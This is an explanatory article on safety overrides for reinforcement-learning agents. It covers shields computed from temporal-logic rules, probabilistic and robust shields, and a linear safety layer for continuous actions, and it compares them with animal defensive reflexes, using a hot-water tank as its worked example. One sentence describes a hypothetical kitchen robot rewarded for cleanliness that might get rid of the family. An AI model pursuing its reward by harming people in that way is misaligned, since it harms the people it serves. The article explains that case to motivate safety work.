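# Shields, safety layers and defensive reflexes: fixed overrides on learned behaviour

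## What shields, safety layers and reflexes have in common

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Some of the actions it tries do harm, so engineers often add a separate component that can replace or forbid an action before it takes effect. A *shield* is a component of this kind computed from a written safety rule. A *safety layer* adjusts continuous quantities, such as a force or a steering angle, by the smallest amount that satisfies a safety constraint. Animals have *defensive reflexes*, which are fast, largely innate protective responses that can move the body against whatever the animal has learned to do. All three are *overrides*, mechanisms that can replace or forbid the action a learner has chosen.

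Reflexes and shields both override learned behaviour. A cook who takes hold of a hot pan pulls her hand away before she has decided anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), one of the first papers to put a shield around a reinforcement learner, uses as its running example an agent that controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to keep the energy bill low. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, so if the agent picks "open" at 94 litres, the valve stays shut. The shield acts while the tank still has room for six more litres, whereas the cook's arm moves only after her skin is hot.

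### Learning by trial and error

At each step the agent observes a *state* (the water level and the valve position), takes an *action* (open or close), and receives a *reward*, which is just a number, such as minus the energy used in the last second. The environment then moves to a new state. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and for each state and action a probability for every state that might come next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and this is what "Markov" means. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state. Learning aims at a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

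$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards lose weight the later they come. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following that policy.

Q-learning, a textbook algorithm, shows where the harm comes in. After each action the agent corrects its estimate:

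$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, so its estimate for opening the valve at 94 litres changes only after it has opened the valve at that level. An agent that starts with no information about overflows therefore has to overflow the tank to learn about them, probably more than once, because each update passes information about the overflow back by only one step. The maximum in the formula slows learning further, because a state gets a low value only when every action available there has a low estimate. With a neural network, the agent can generalise from one state to neighbouring ones and avoid some of these accidents, but it still has to learn from others.

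This is tolerable for a tank, but Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, point out that some mistakes, such as severe injury or death, end all further learning, so "learning safely" at first looks like a paradox. An agent can learn safely if some of its knowledge doesn't come from its own accidents. Animals inherit some of this knowledge and gain more by watching others get hurt. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise argue that a machine needs outside knowledge to explore without ever entering an undesirable state. Glukhov (2022) argues for this in an opinion paper, *Reward is not enough*, without an experiment, though the claim hardly needs one. His example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. It might get rid of every source of mess, including the family, and Glukhov thinks it absurd to let it discover by trial and error that it must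 not.

The problem also remains after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that even an agent that has stopped exploring and uses the best actions it has found isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

### Three ways to restrain an agent

The same overview sorts safe reinforcement learning into three families: shaping the reward, adding a separate cost function, and blocking unsafe actions as they come up.

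The simplest way to shape the reward is to subtract a penalty for harm. The agent then learns from $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $c_t$ measures the harm at step $t$ and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This *learned penalty* lets the agent trade harm against reward. Suppose the penalty for an overflow is 50 units, and opening the valve at a risky moment saves energy worth 1 unit. An agent that has estimated everything correctly will open the valve whenever the chance of an overflow is below 2 per cent. The designer may be happy with that threshold, but has to find a suitable $\lambda$ first.

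A budget keeps harm in a separate account. In a *constrained Markov decision process* the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

that is, the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget $b$. No amount of extra reward can buy a policy that exceeds it. The expectation sign deserves attention, however. If $c_t$ is 1 when the tank overflows and 0 otherwise, and each run contains at most one overflow, then a budget of 0.1 permits a policy that floods the floor in one run out of ten. The constraint also describes the policy at which learning should end up. On the way there the agent has to estimate the costs, usually by incurring some. (A common solution method even turns the budget back into a penalty and raises $\lambda$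 for as long as the measured cost is too high.)

An override acts between the policy and the environment, without changing the objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual forms: a *mask* that removes unsafe options from a list, a check that rejects an unsafe choice, or a *projection* that moves a continuous action to a nearby safe one. The environment receives only the actions the override allows, whatever the policy has learned so far. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore claim that a shield maintains its safety rule however fast or slowly the learning converges. The claim holds only if the model of the environment is correct, so an override without a sound model has no such guarantee.

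The families mix in practice. In *Bresa*, a method for robots that have to touch things, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) state their problem as a constrained Markov decision process and then enforce safety with an override. A designer can also run a shield while subtracting reward for risky proposals. The families differ in how they treat harm, and Mahajan and Seymour suspect that this difference matters in psychology too. Some harms may be exchangeable for reward, while severe tissue damage might be better modelled as a limit that no reward can move.

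### The five parts of an override

Control engineers call devices of this kind safety filters. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), following earlier work by Hsu and colleagues, divides a filter into a monitor that scores the risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the fallback applies. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives nearly the same definition. For a comparison with animals, it helps to split the monitor into what the mechanism senses and what it protects, because the two can differ. Learning also needs its own entry, which brings the total to five parts.

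| Part | Hand on a hot pan | Valve on a nearly full tank |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Heat at the skin | A proposal to open the valve, checked against the water level |
| Boundary it defends | Roughly, the onset of tissue damage | The last states from which the agent can still rule out an overflow |
| Substitute action | Pulling the arm back | Keeping the valve shut |
| Rule for who is in control | Spinal reflex first, voluntary movement afterwards | Shield if the proposal is unsafe, agent otherwise |
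| What the learner is told | A signal that reaches the brain after the withdrawal | The designer's choice: a punishment for the proposal, or the reward that the substitute earned |

Shields and reflexes differ most plainly in what triggers them. A shield checks each proposed action and intervenes only if the action is unsafe, whereas heat on the skin triggers withdrawal whatever the person was about to do. Bresa falls between the two. A neural network estimates the risk of each small movement while the robot carries out a larger one, and an estimate above a fixed threshold interrupts the movement. The check runs in the robot's fast control loop because an action that looked safe at the start can become dangerous partway through.

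Alshiekh and colleagues compute the *boundary* from the safety rule and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment that allows for everything the real one might do. Zhang and colleagues have no such model, so they train a network to learn the boundary from examples. For a simulated navigation task, they collected 100,000 transitions, about 5,000 of which ended in a *violation*, an event that breaks the safety rule. They kept the share of violations at 5 per cent or more because the network could not otherwise learn what was unsafe. Learning a boundary therefore still requires some violations, although in simulation they do no real damage. In animals, much of the equivalent experience presumably accumulated through evolution.

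An override's *substitute action* must itself be safe. A hand that jerks away from a hot pan can still land on a knife. Engineered systems face a stricter condition. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, the safety guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state that the fallback policy, often braking or landing, can keep safe. Some shields need no substitute because they give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Others replace an unsafe choice after the agent has made it. The simplest version substitutes an arbitrary safe action, while a gentler one substitutes the safe action that the agent ranks next.

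Most existing filters either leave the learned policy in full control or override it completely, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* observes. Others share control. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that measures how much room would remain if braking started now, and mixes the policy's command with braking at a fixed ratio once that room falls below a threshold. Humanoid robots need some kind of sharing, since a robot that relies on its learned policy for balance may fall over if a reflex shuts that policy out. Any rule for dividing control must also specify when the policy regains it.

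The three-part definition doesn't cover what the learner is told, and it would apply equally well to a controller that never learns. For a learning agent, this must be specified, because when an override replaces the action the agent proposed, the reward results from the replacement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the part of the agent that estimates values learn from the executed action. Zhang and colleagues store executed actions for training and report that their preliminary tests favoured this over storing the intended ones.

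### Who draws the comparison

Two groups of researchers have put engineered and biological protection side by side, and they have not made the same comparison.

In their October 2026 review, the computational neuroscientists Mahajan and Seymour adopt a classification from a 2015 survey by García and Fernández and treat its two classes as the ends of a spectrum. Methods at one end change the optimisation criterion, so that safety becomes part of what the agent maximises. These include constrained Markov decision processes and objectives that focus on the worst outcomes. Methods at the other end change how the agent explores, through inherited starting values, demonstrations by a teacher or a preference for predictable regions. Mahajan and Seymour say that changing the criterion solves an approximate problem correctly, while changing exploration gives an approximate solution to the correct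 problem. They think engineers have formalised the criterion end far better, while the evidence from animals is richest at the exploration end.

Shields don't fit neatly into this scheme. They prevent dangerous actions before the agent takes them, which is how the review describes the exploration end of its spectrum, but they typically stay in place after exploration has finished. The review doesn't discuss shields that engineers synthesise from a formal rule. It mentions safety-layer methods once, at the other end of the spectrum, in connection with constrained Markov decision processes.

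Its biological comparisons describe weaker protection than a shield provides. The main one concerns the *Pavlovian bias*, a pull towards an innate response, such as withdrawing, when harm is expected, whether or not the response helps. Mahajan and Seymour interpret the fear system behind this bias as a separate controller that weakly limits cumulative pain while another system pursues reward, and they call the result a soft constraint. They also suggest that learned reflexes might approximate the solution of a constrained problem with little computation. Both ideas liken biological protection to a bias or a cost limit, and neither equates a reflex with a proof that a bad state cannot be reached.

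Roboticists compare shields and reflexes more literally, by where the mechanism sits. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes touch reflexes for a humanoid robot, cites the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues under reflexive control, next to collision detectors modelled on the locust. In its account, these systems share a dedicated pathway that sensing triggers directly and that acts before slower deliberation can. Zhang and colleagues likewise model Bresa on the spinal cord, which responds faster than the brain. A shield fits this description only partly. It sits outside the policy, but its value doesn't come from speed. The tank's shield is useful because its designers worked out the next few seconds in advance, and it would be just as useful if the agent were slow.

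Having these parts in common doesn't establish that reflexes and shields are the same kind of thing, because very different devices have them too. A household fuse has a trigger (the heat of the current in a thin wire), a boundary (what the wiring can carry), a substitute (no current) and a rule for control (off until somebody replaces it), but it isn't evidence about how spinal cords work. The comparison is useful because findings about reflexes suggest questions about shields, and vice versa. Mahajan and Seymour report that hunger and thirst can suppress sustained pain, which raises the question of what need, if any, should loosen a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if, according to the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation. This raises the question of how often a reflex cancels a movement that would have done no harm.

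## Computing a shield from a written safety rule

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield in advance from a rule and a model, without any training, so they can prove how little it forbids. The method turns the rule into a small state machine and combines it with the model. It then works backwards from every possible violation to find the last states from which the agent can still prevent it.

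### Writing the rule down

The hot-water tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Households draw between 0 and 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds.

The designer states these demands in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for claims about sequences of events. It adds a few time operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "if". Two of them are enough here: $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule for the tank is

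$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
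$$

Under the second line, if the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third line applies the same rule to opening.

The method works for *safety rules*, which require that something bad never happens. Any sequence of events that breaks a safety rule does so at a definite moment, such as an overflow, after which no continuation can repair it. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety rule, because a drone still in the air might yet arrive. Adding a 30-minute deadline makes it one, because a drone that misses the deadline has broken the rule for good. Without a deadline, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, a shield can still stop the drone from draining its battery on the way, but it can't easily make the drone arrive. If the shield steps in to force progress, it may do so too early,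 just before the agent would have made progress anyway.

Every safety rule in this logic translates into a *safety automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that reads one observation and one action at each step and changes state accordingly. Some of its states count as safe, and the rule holds as long as the machine stays in them. For the tank, the states record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds, or three or more. That makes six states, plus an error state for violations. The states don't need to record the water level, because each observation already gives it as below 1 litre, between 1 and 99, or above 99.

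### Adding a model of the tank

The automaton for the rule allows levels of both 94 and 99 litres, and it doesn't describe how the level can change. To find out that opening the valve at 94 litres is unsafe, the designer needs a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes these changes. While the valve is open, the level can stay the same (1 litre in, 1 litre out) or rise by up to 2 litres per second (2 in, none out). While the valve is closed, the level can stay the same or fall by up to 1 litre per second.

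The abstraction lists possibilities without giving them probabilities, and some of them may never occur in the real tank. It can also leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. The tank's abstraction ignores energy consumption, although the designer wants a learning agent because consumption depends on the water level in some unknown way. In another example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learns to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The car's state consists of its position and heading, but its shield's only input is which side of the car, if any, is within 60 pixels of a wall.

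### Playing against the environment

The next step treats safety as a two-player game. The environment moves by producing an observation, and the agent's side answers with an action. The agent's side wins if the rule holds forever. This is a worst-case model, in which households draw water in order to flood the cellar. A strategy that wins against such households also wins against ordinary ones.

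A position in the game is a pair $(q, m)$, where $q$ is the current state of the rule's automaton and $m$ the current state of the abstraction. An observation $l$ and an action $a$ move both at once:

$$\delta\big((q,m),\,l,\,a\big) = \big(\delta_{\text{rule}}(q,(l,a)),\; \delta_{\text{model}}(m,(l,a))\big)$$

A position is safe if the rule has not been broken, or if the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes. The second condition means that the agent's side wins automatically if the real tank departs from the model. Without it, the opponent could win by moves that no real tank can make, such as filling instantly.

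Alshiekh and colleagues report that the game for the water tank has 602 positions after they merge all violations into one error position and all departures from the model into one "paradise" position. This total is consistent with six valve histories times a hundred water levels, plus the two merged positions.

To solve the game, an algorithm starts from the set $D_0$ of unsafe positions and keeps adding positions from which the environment can force a way into the set:

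$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\,g : \text{for some observation } l,\ \delta(g,l,a) \in D_i \text{ for every action } a\,\}$$

After finitely many rounds, the backward pass finds no more positions to exclude. The remaining positions form the *winning region* $W$, where the agent can obey the rule whatever the environment does. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the pass takes time proportional to the size of the game. Because it works backward from violations, the shield can act early. A car heading for a cliff leaves the winning region once its braking distance exceeds the road ahead, before anything unusual has happened.

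### Why the limit is 93 litres

Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the agent tries to open it at 93 litres. Once open, it has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and nobody draws any water, so the level rises from 93 to 95, 97 and 99. The agent can then close the valve, and the level can't rise further. From 94 litres, the same three seconds end at $94 + 3 \times 2 = 100$, which breaks the rule.

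The lower limit works the same way. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. A tank at 3 litres could run dry in that time, while one at 4 would keep at least 1, so an open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4. Once those three seconds have passed, the agent can keep the valve closed at 2 litres and open it at 1, because inflow is never smaller than outflow while the valve is open.

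| Current setting of the valve | Highest level at which "open" is safe | Lowest level at which "close" is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for three seconds or more | 93 | 2 |
| Open for three seconds or more | 97 | 4 |

Alshiekh and colleagues give the figures 93 and 4, and the other two follow from the same arithmetic in whole litres. So at 95 litres, the action "open" is safe if the valve has been open for three seconds and unsafe if it has been closed. A simple cut-off on the water level would apply the same limit in both cases, so it would either block some safe actions or let the tank overflow.

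Most of the 602 positions are winning. The losing ones are those in which the valve has just moved and the level is close to a limit. For example, if the valve opened one second ago and the tank now holds 96 litres, two more seconds of full inflow bring it to 100, and the rule doesn't let the agent close the valve in time. The level might still stay below 100 if somebody runs a bath, but the agent can't count on that.

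### Before or after the agent chooses

The last step depends on which kind of shield the designer wants. A *pre-action shield* (the paper's word is "preemptive") gives the agent a list of safe actions. In position $g$, after observation $l$, the list is

$$\text{Safe}(g,l) = \{\,a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\,\}$$

A *post-action shield* ("post-posed") checks the agent's choice $a$ against the same list:

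$$
\text{Output}(g,l,a) =
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } a \in \text{Safe}(g,l)\\
\text{a fixed member of } \text{Safe}(g,l) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

With only two actions, the difference is small. When the tank is at 94 litres and the valve has been closed for some time, the pre-action list contains only "close", and the post-action shield changes "open" to "close". With more actions, several may be safe, and the pre-action form lets the agent choose among them, while the post-action shield chooses the replacement itself. The pre-action form needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of some common algorithms do. The post-action form works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no access to the shield's state.

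A shield of either form can be converted into the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how. The pre-action shield's list contains every choice that the post-action shield would leave unchanged. In the other direction, the post-action shield replaces any choice that isn't on the list with a safe one.

### Two guarantees and what they rest on

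Alshiekh and colleagues prove two things about both forms.

*Correctness* means that the agent never breaks the rule and never runs out of actions. If the game starts inside the winning region, then whatever the environment does next, at least one action keeps the game in the region, because otherwise the backward pass would have removed the current position. The shield allows only such actions, so the next position is also in the region, and the same argument applies at every later step. Since the region contains no violations, the rule holds as long as the environment stays within the abstraction.

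*Minimal interference* means that no shield could forbid less and still be correct for every environment that fits the abstraction. The shield blocks an action only if it leads out of the winning region. From there, whatever the agent does, the environment can reach a violation through moves that the abstraction allows. Suppose a second environment matches everything observed so far and gives each of these moves a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action creates a risk of violation that the agent cannot later reduce to zero, so a shield that allowed the action would be incorrect. Since nothing observed so far distinguishes this environment from the actual one, the shield has to block the action in both.

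The proof does not rule out false blocks. If the household always draws at least half a litre a second, opening the valve at 94 litres raises the level to at most 98.5 litres, but the shield still forbids it. Only a tighter abstraction would remove this block. Minimal interference is thus relative to the model, and a minimally interfering shield can still be very restrictive if its model is loose.

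Correctness rests on three assumptions, and the tank can fail by each of them.

- The rule has to contain everything that matters. The tank's rule has no clause about temperature, so the shield would allow the agent to deliver scalding water.
- The abstraction has to be sound. If a change in the mains pressure raises the inflow to 3 litres a second, an opening that the shield permits at 93 litres ends at 102.
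- The sensors have to be right. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, the shield permits an opening at a displayed 93 and a true 95, which can take the tank to 101.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield can keep a drone out of states marked "collision" but can't make the drone's camera recognise an obstacle. If a shield is built exactly as the formulas prescribe, an observation that contradicts its model puts the game in the paradise position, where the agent's side has already won and every action counts as safe. From then on, the shield blocks nothing. That is harmless in a proof, but a real tank especially needs protection when the model is wrong, so a designer would want to add an alarm or a fallback action for this case.

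If the winning region is empty or doesn't include the starting position, no shield exists, and the designer has to weaken the rule or improve the equipment.

Shields for small problems are quick to compute. On a 2014-era desktop processor, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second and the shields for the car and a nine-by-nine grid world in two seconds each. The amount of computation depends on the size of the rule's automaton multiplied by the size of the abstraction, and not on the parts of the environment that the abstraction leaves out. This makes the approach workable, since a complete model of a realistic environment would usually be far too large. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports shields for environments with billions of states and adds that real applications may need shields for much larger ones.

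### Rules that allow some risk

In a game against a hostile environment, an unlikely accident counts as much as a likely one. If a drone's motor can fail at any moment, no action is absolutely safe, and the method produces no shield. Designers then put the probabilities back into the model and require only that the risk be low. They usually also measure the risk over a limited number of steps $h$, such as the length of the mission, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step makes an accident almost certain.

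The standard construction calculates the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from each state. Let $x_k(s)$ be the smallest possible probability of a violation within $k$ steps. It equals 1 in states that violate the rule and 0 in all others when $k = 0$. For the remaining cases,

$$x_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{k-1}(s')$$

The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s') \le \theta$, where $\theta$ is the acceptable risk. An action is therefore allowed if the agent could still keep the risk within the limit by behaving as safely as possible afterwards. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

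The shield checks only that the agent could behave safely after an action, and nothing obliges the agent to do so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a chain of four decisions. At each one, action A is free of risk and action B causes a violation with probability 0.1. The limit for the whole chain is also 0.1, so a policy may take B once. But the shield allows B at every decision, because B followed by nothing but A would stay within the limit. An agent that takes B all four times has a risk of $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, more than three times the limit. The overview still prefers this construction, because the alternatives tend to be hard to compute and overcautious. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own shield. The shield's restriction is *memoryless*, meaning that it depends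 only on the present state, and the agent may still reach states in which the guarantee no longer holds.

Heck and colleagues show that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both be safe and leave every safe policy alone. A shield can do both when the limit is exactly zero, as in the original construction.

The proof needs only five states. A coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room, each with a safe door and a bad door that leads to a violation. The probability of a violation must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the bad door in only one of the rooms is within this limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in a violation. Suppose the agent is in the left room and picks the bad door. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a policy that would have taken the safe door in the right room and so was within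 the limit. If the shield allows it, it must block the bad door in the right room to enforce the limit, and then it interferes with a policy that would have taken the safe door in the left room. The problem arises because the limit applies to everything the policy might do, but the shield has access only to what the agent does on this occasion.

Heck and colleagues address this problem with an *optimistic shield*, which keeps a running total of the risk taken along the path so far. Each choice adds the difference between its risk and that of the safest choice available, multiplied by the probability of getting that far. The shield allows a choice if the total stays within the limit. This works well on the chain. The first B brings the total to 0.1, and a second would add $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and bring it to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The method fails in the two rooms, because the total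 is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ in either room and the shield allows both bad doors. The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst about every path not taken. It is always safe, but in the paper's tests it permitted the same actions as a shield with zero tolerance.

In the two rooms, a shield between these two can permit the bad door on the left and forbid it on the right, or the reverse. Neither version can permit any further policy without becoming unsafe, and the paper calls such shields *saturated*. To approach such a shield, Heck and colleagues start from the zero-tolerance shield and take recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led up to it. They add a choice to the permitted set if the worst policy that the enlarged set allows is still within the limit. The order of the records matters, since permitting a useless choice early can use up the allowance needed for a useful one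 later. The shield can also grow while it is in use, but only between episodes, because updating it during an episode can let unsafe policies through even though every version of the shield is safe.

### What a shield loses without a memory

These shields need storage to record how the agent reached its present state, so Heck and colleagues also tried a memoryless version. Its weakness is clearest when an agent can return to the same place. Suppose a shortcut carries a risk of 0.1, the limit is 0.1, and the agent can take the shortcut any number of times. A shield with memory can permit the shortcut once, but a memoryless shield has to permit it on every visit or on none, so a safe one never permits it.

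The size of the loss depends on the task. The table gives results for an agent trained for reward alone, with a limit of 0.2. In the larger of two drone-delivery tasks, the drone can crash into obstacles or other drones. In the power-management task, a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out.

| Shield | Drone delivery: actions allowed | Drone delivery: risk of violation | Power management: actions allowed | Power management: risk of violation |
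|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | 16.0% | 0 | 77.1% | 0 |
| Memoryless, built from records | 16.0% | 0 | 92.4% | 0.155 |
| With memory, built from records | 74.3% | 0.200 | 90.8% | 0.097 |
| With memory, built during use | 73.3% | 0.197 | 87.0% | 0.062 |

In the drone task the memoryless shield did no better than zero tolerance, while the shields with a memory allowed more than four times as many actions and still kept to the limit. In power management the memoryless shield did slightly better, probably because a single record determines what to do in a state for every history that leads there, so the shield generalises faster from the same data. Heck and colleagues also tested a simpler and older type of shield, which blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set amount. In the power-management task it blocked nothing, and the risk stayed at 0.479 even where the limit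 was 0.01.

Giving a shield memory adds moderate computational overhead. In the larger drone task, a model with about 87,000 states, the zero-tolerance shield handled about 2,200 queries a second on one processor core. Of the two shields with memory, the one built from records handled 1,800 and the one that grows during use handled 900. The zero-tolerance shield needed about 10 megabytes, and none of the shields needed more than 500. In most of the tasks, the shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps.

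### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

All these calculations take the transition probabilities as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate them. An estimate from a few hundred trials can easily be too low, and a shield computed from it will permit too much.

*Robust* shields replace each probability with a range. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) try every action in every state of a simulator and compute a confidence interval for each possible outcome. If an outcome never occurs, the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval of the type they use is 0.31 after 10 trials, 0.036 after 100 and about 0.0002 after 20,000. Their actual intervals are wider, because they want 95 per cent confidence that all the ranges in the model are right at once. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges,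 which brings back the hostile opponent, but with much tighter limits on what it can do.

In this design the agent carries a *violation budget* $y$, which starts at the acceptable risk. With every action $a$ it also decides how to divide the budget among the states that might come next, by giving each such state $s'$ an allowance $v(s')$. The shield accepts a randomised choice $\rho$ of actions and allowances if

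$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)\sim\rho}\Big[\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s')\Big] \le y \qquad\text{with } v(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of transition probabilities compatible with the ranges. The number $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the risk that remains in $s'$ if the agent acts as safely as it can and the probabilities are as bad as the ranges permit. The condition requires that the expected budget the agent passes on to the next state, under the worst probabilities in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, does not exceed its current budget.

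Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that satisfies the condition is safe for all probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent using the shield loses little or no reward compared with the best safe policy, and none if $\beta$ is exact. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the agent supplies information that an ordinary shield lacks. In the two-room example, the agent has a budget of 0.5 before the coin toss, and it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the other way round. The assignment specifies what the agent will do in the room it doesn't enter. In their experiments, however, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simpler scheme that spreads the spare budget evenly over the possible next states. In the two rooms that would mean 0.5 for each, so the agent could not assign all its risk to one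 of them.

The experiments included a Pacman game in which the coins allow up to $2^{28}$ configurations. Coins do not affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, so the shield uses an abstraction of 4,624 states that covers only positions and directions. Another task had a more elaborate rule, under which a robot that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. The robust shields met the required level of safety in all the tasks, while shields computed from plain estimates often missed it when the number of samples was small or moderate. The experiments used 15 episodes per configuration and three random seeds, which is thin evidence where the limit is 5 per cent or lower, so the proof is stronger support for the shields' safety than these results.

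The main drawback is the amount of data needed. With too few samples, the ranges are so wide that no shield exists, and with slightly more, the shield is safe but very restrictive. At 20,000 samples for each of five actions in each of 225 cells, the grid world takes 22.5 million simulated steps. These steps have to include the dangerous actions, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot on a real staircase. Sampling also can't prove that an event is impossible, so the designer has to know in advance which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

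Ranges for the transition probabilities don't help if the shield is wrong about the present state. For uncertain sensing there are *probabilistic logic shields*, a 2023 method that *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes. A neural network estimates how likely it is that, say, an obstacle is ahead, and a logical rule turns such estimates into a probability that each action is safe. The shield then multiplies the policy's own probabilities by these numbers and rescales them:

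$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\;\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose the policy would go forward with probability 0.8 and wait with probability 0.2. Going forward is safe with probability 0.5, and waiting is certainly safe. The shielded policy still goes forward two times out of three. The shield rules out an action only if its probability of being safe is zero. It discourages other risky actions in proportion to their risk, but sets no limit on the total risk. It also evaluates only the next action, without the backward pass that lets the tank's shield act three seconds ahead.

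## Correcting a continuous action just before it is executed

A shield can check both of the tank agent's actions, but it can't check every torque available to a robot arm's agent, because torques vary continuously. Dividing the range into steps doesn't help much, since ten levels for each of seven joints already give ten million combinations, and the best safe torque may lie between two levels. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, point out that with a finite list of actions, a designer can train a classifier in advance and prune the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, their method solves a small geometry problem to find the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposes. If the proposed action is already safe, the method leaves it unchanged.

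### The linear safety layer

Dalal and colleagues start from a *safety signal*, a measurable quantity that has to stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. Let $\bar c(s)$ be its present value and $C$ the limit. They assume that the action $a$ changes the signal over one time step by an amount that is linear in the action:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The vector $g(s)$ is the *sensitivity*. Each entry gives the rise in the signal per unit of one component of the action. A neural network computes $g(s)$ from the state, so the sensitivity can vary between states in complicated ways, but within any one state the effect of the action has to be linear.

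Dalal and colleagues let the agent act at random for 1,000 episodes per task, then trained the network to predict the recorded changes. Ten hidden neurons were enough. Varied data mattered more than a close fit. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted more accurately but worked less well as a safety layer.

With the linear model in place, the nearest safe action is the solution of

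$$\min_a\; \tfrac12\,\lVert a-\mu(s)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a\le C$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's proposal. The constraint cuts the space of actions along a flat boundary, with the safe actions on one side. If the proposal lies on the unsafe side, the nearest safe point is on the boundary, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to it. The vector $g$ points in exactly that direction, so the answer has the form $a^*=\mu-\lambda g$. Inserting this into the constraint, with equality, gives $\lambda$. A maximum with zero covers the case in which the proposal is already safe:

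$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\bar c(s)+g^\top\mu-C}{g^\top g}\right),\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda g$$

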